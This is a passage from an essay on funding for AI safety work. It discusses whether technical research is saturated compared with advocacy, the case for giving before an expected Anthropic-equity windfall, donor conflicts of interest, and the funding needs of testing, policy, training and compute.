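Some donors and campaigners say that technical research already has plenty of money while political advocacy has far too little. Restrictions on the new fortunes support the claim about advocacy. Anthropic says that the equity in its Public Benefit Fund will not pay for lobbying or political giving. American charities can't support candidates and can do only limited lobbying, so money already in charitable accounts is hard to use for politics. Advocacy groups therefore often need donors who will give from their own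 income without a tax deduction.

Donors' preferences may matter as much as the rules. Transformer thinks little money from sales of Anthropic stock is likely to go to Evitable, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient Giving might instead have refused because it thought the campaign would do little good or some harm.

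A shortage of money also doesn't prove that the next dollar would achieve much. A political campaign's opponents may respond to a large gift by raising more themselves, and a clumsy campaign could lose support that quieter policy work had won. People who think technical research is saturated also need evidence beyond the fact that it gets more money than advocacy, because both could still have far too little.

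### Giving before the windfall

Jeff Kaufman, who directs a disease detection project at SecureBio, argued in December 2025 that a donor who expects a lot of money to reach their favourite charities next year should give now, because each dollar is worth more before that money arrives. He expected to follow this reasoning in his own giving, according to Transformer.

His argument doesn't depend on the windfall being certain. If AI safety is equally likely to get the extra $2.24 billion a year or nothing extra, a dollar given afterwards is worth on average 56% of a dollar given now with logarithmic returns, and 67% with square-root returns. To do as much good, a donor who waits would need their savings to grow by about 80% with logarithmic returns or 50% with square-root returns. Donors who hold Anthropic shares might see that growth, but mostly in cases where other shareholders are also richer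 and giving more.

The argument for giving early is weaker when later donors would have funded the same thing anyway. If a group can wait until spring for a new office, giving it the money in December gains a few months at most. The argument is stronger for work that has to happen before the large gifts arrive, such as training supervisors, starting organisations or keeping a good team from breaking up.

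Many Anthropic employees can't act on this advice while most of their shares are locked, although Anthropic did let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares after a funding round in February. For now, the argument applies mainly to donors with other sources of money. But if these donors all spend their savings in expectation of a windfall that never comes, the field will have started projects that nobody can keep paying for, as it did before FTX collapsed.

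### Donors with a stake in the work

Many of the new donors will have made their money from the companies that AI safety groups study, test or want to regulate. Anthropic's safety policy, updated in February 2026, recommends that companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the update, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for groups that might do the reviewing. A reviewer could own no Anthropic shares and still know that a harsh report might upset the donors who pay its salaries.

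Karnofsky also favours work that helps companies reduce risks without slowing them down. Critics quoted by Transformer suspect that employees like this view because it protects their wealth, and predict that employees will fund charities whose work suits their company. Employees might also make the same grants for good reasons. They know which safety measures companies could realistically adopt, and a cheap measure that every company adopts may do more good than an expensive one that they all resist.

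OpenAI has a more direct version of this problem. The OpenAI Foundation's board controls the company and also receives recommendations from the foundation's grant staff, including for independent testing of AI models. In September 2026 a critic responding to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* argued that AI companies had "heavily captured" AI safety. The critic, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, said that ties to these companies had led safety researchers to act with less integrity. This is one insider's opinion, but it describes pressures, such as friendships and hopes of future work, that a grant agreement can't easily remove.

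Coefficient Giving also has such ties. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of its money, was an early investor in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to a spokesperson quoted by the New York Times. A rise in Anthropic's value would therefore not enrich them, but it would still leave more money for the causes they support. Transformer, which has reported on these conflicts, discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving.

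The practical danger for donors worried about saturation is that money will concentrate in the work that AI companies like. If the field consists of two equal halves that each receive $150 million a year, and donors give another $1 billion a year only to the half that companies like, then with logarithmic returns an additional dollar in that half does 13% as much good as it did before. An additional dollar in the other half still does as much good as before. The extra $1 billion also does about 30% less good than it would if donors had divided it equally. Someone looking only at total funding could conclude that AI safety had more than enough money, even though half the field had received none of the increase.

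There is no public record yet of how Anthropic's founders and staff will divide their gifts, so the prediction that they will avoid funding critics of the company is untested. They could make the prediction easier to check by publishing the grants they make and the requests they refuse. They could also let someone with no stake in Anthropic choose the groups that review the company's work, though those groups would still know where the money came from.

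### How close each kind of work is

Technical research is probably the part of AI safety closest to relative saturation. Its grants have shown the clearest recent growth, and AI companies also spend a lot on it. A donor should count that spending where it buys the same results, because funding a method that a company would have developed anyway adds little. Some popular topics may already be at Good Ventures' bar. AI safety as a whole still seems to have room, since grants could triple without an obvious fall in quality, but an extra $1 billion a year would worry me most in technical research.

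Independent testing differs from other technical research because companies can't supply it themselves. METR can't take the OpenAI Foundation's money, so donors can infer almost nothing about METR's need from that foundation's wealth. Companies can still limit what testing groups examine, but donors without ties to those companies seem unlikely to over-fund the groups soon.

Policy research and standards also look under-funded, but the gap is much smaller than what the new fortunes could supply. Policy groups need people whom officials trust, and that trust takes time to build. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025), a coalition of large foundations plans to spend $500 million over five years on AI's effects on democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security. Little of that would count as preventing severe harm from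 advanced AI, but the $100 million a year could fund some of the same institutions and increase competition for the same policy staff.

Public advocacy is probably the furthest from having all the money it could spend, because much of the new wealth is subject to legal limits on funding it or belongs to donors who are reluctant to. The value of an extra dollar is also most uncertain there, and could be negative. Donors have better reason to fund several modest campaigns and see how the public responds than to give one group $100 million at the start.

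More training places are worth paying for only if graduates can find good supervision and jobs afterwards. In late 2026 that depends heavily on whether the windfall arrives. If AI safety spending grows to $2 billion a year, today's programmes are far too small and should already be training the people the field will need as supervisors in 2029. If spending stays at $300 million, expanding them greatly would leave more graduates competing for the same few posts. Paying experienced researchers to learn to manage others is safer, because they would be useful at either level of spending.

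Safety groups can spend more money on computing, and spend it faster, than on anything else, so excess funding is hardest to notice there. A group can spend $50 million on chips in a year without hiring anyone, but the value of its experiments depends on the questions they are meant to answer. The OpenAI Foundation expects its grantees to increasingly use AI resources it provides, so another donor who gives a grantee money for computing may duplicate the foundation's gift. That donor should first ask whether the grantee would rather have money to hire someone to interpret the results.
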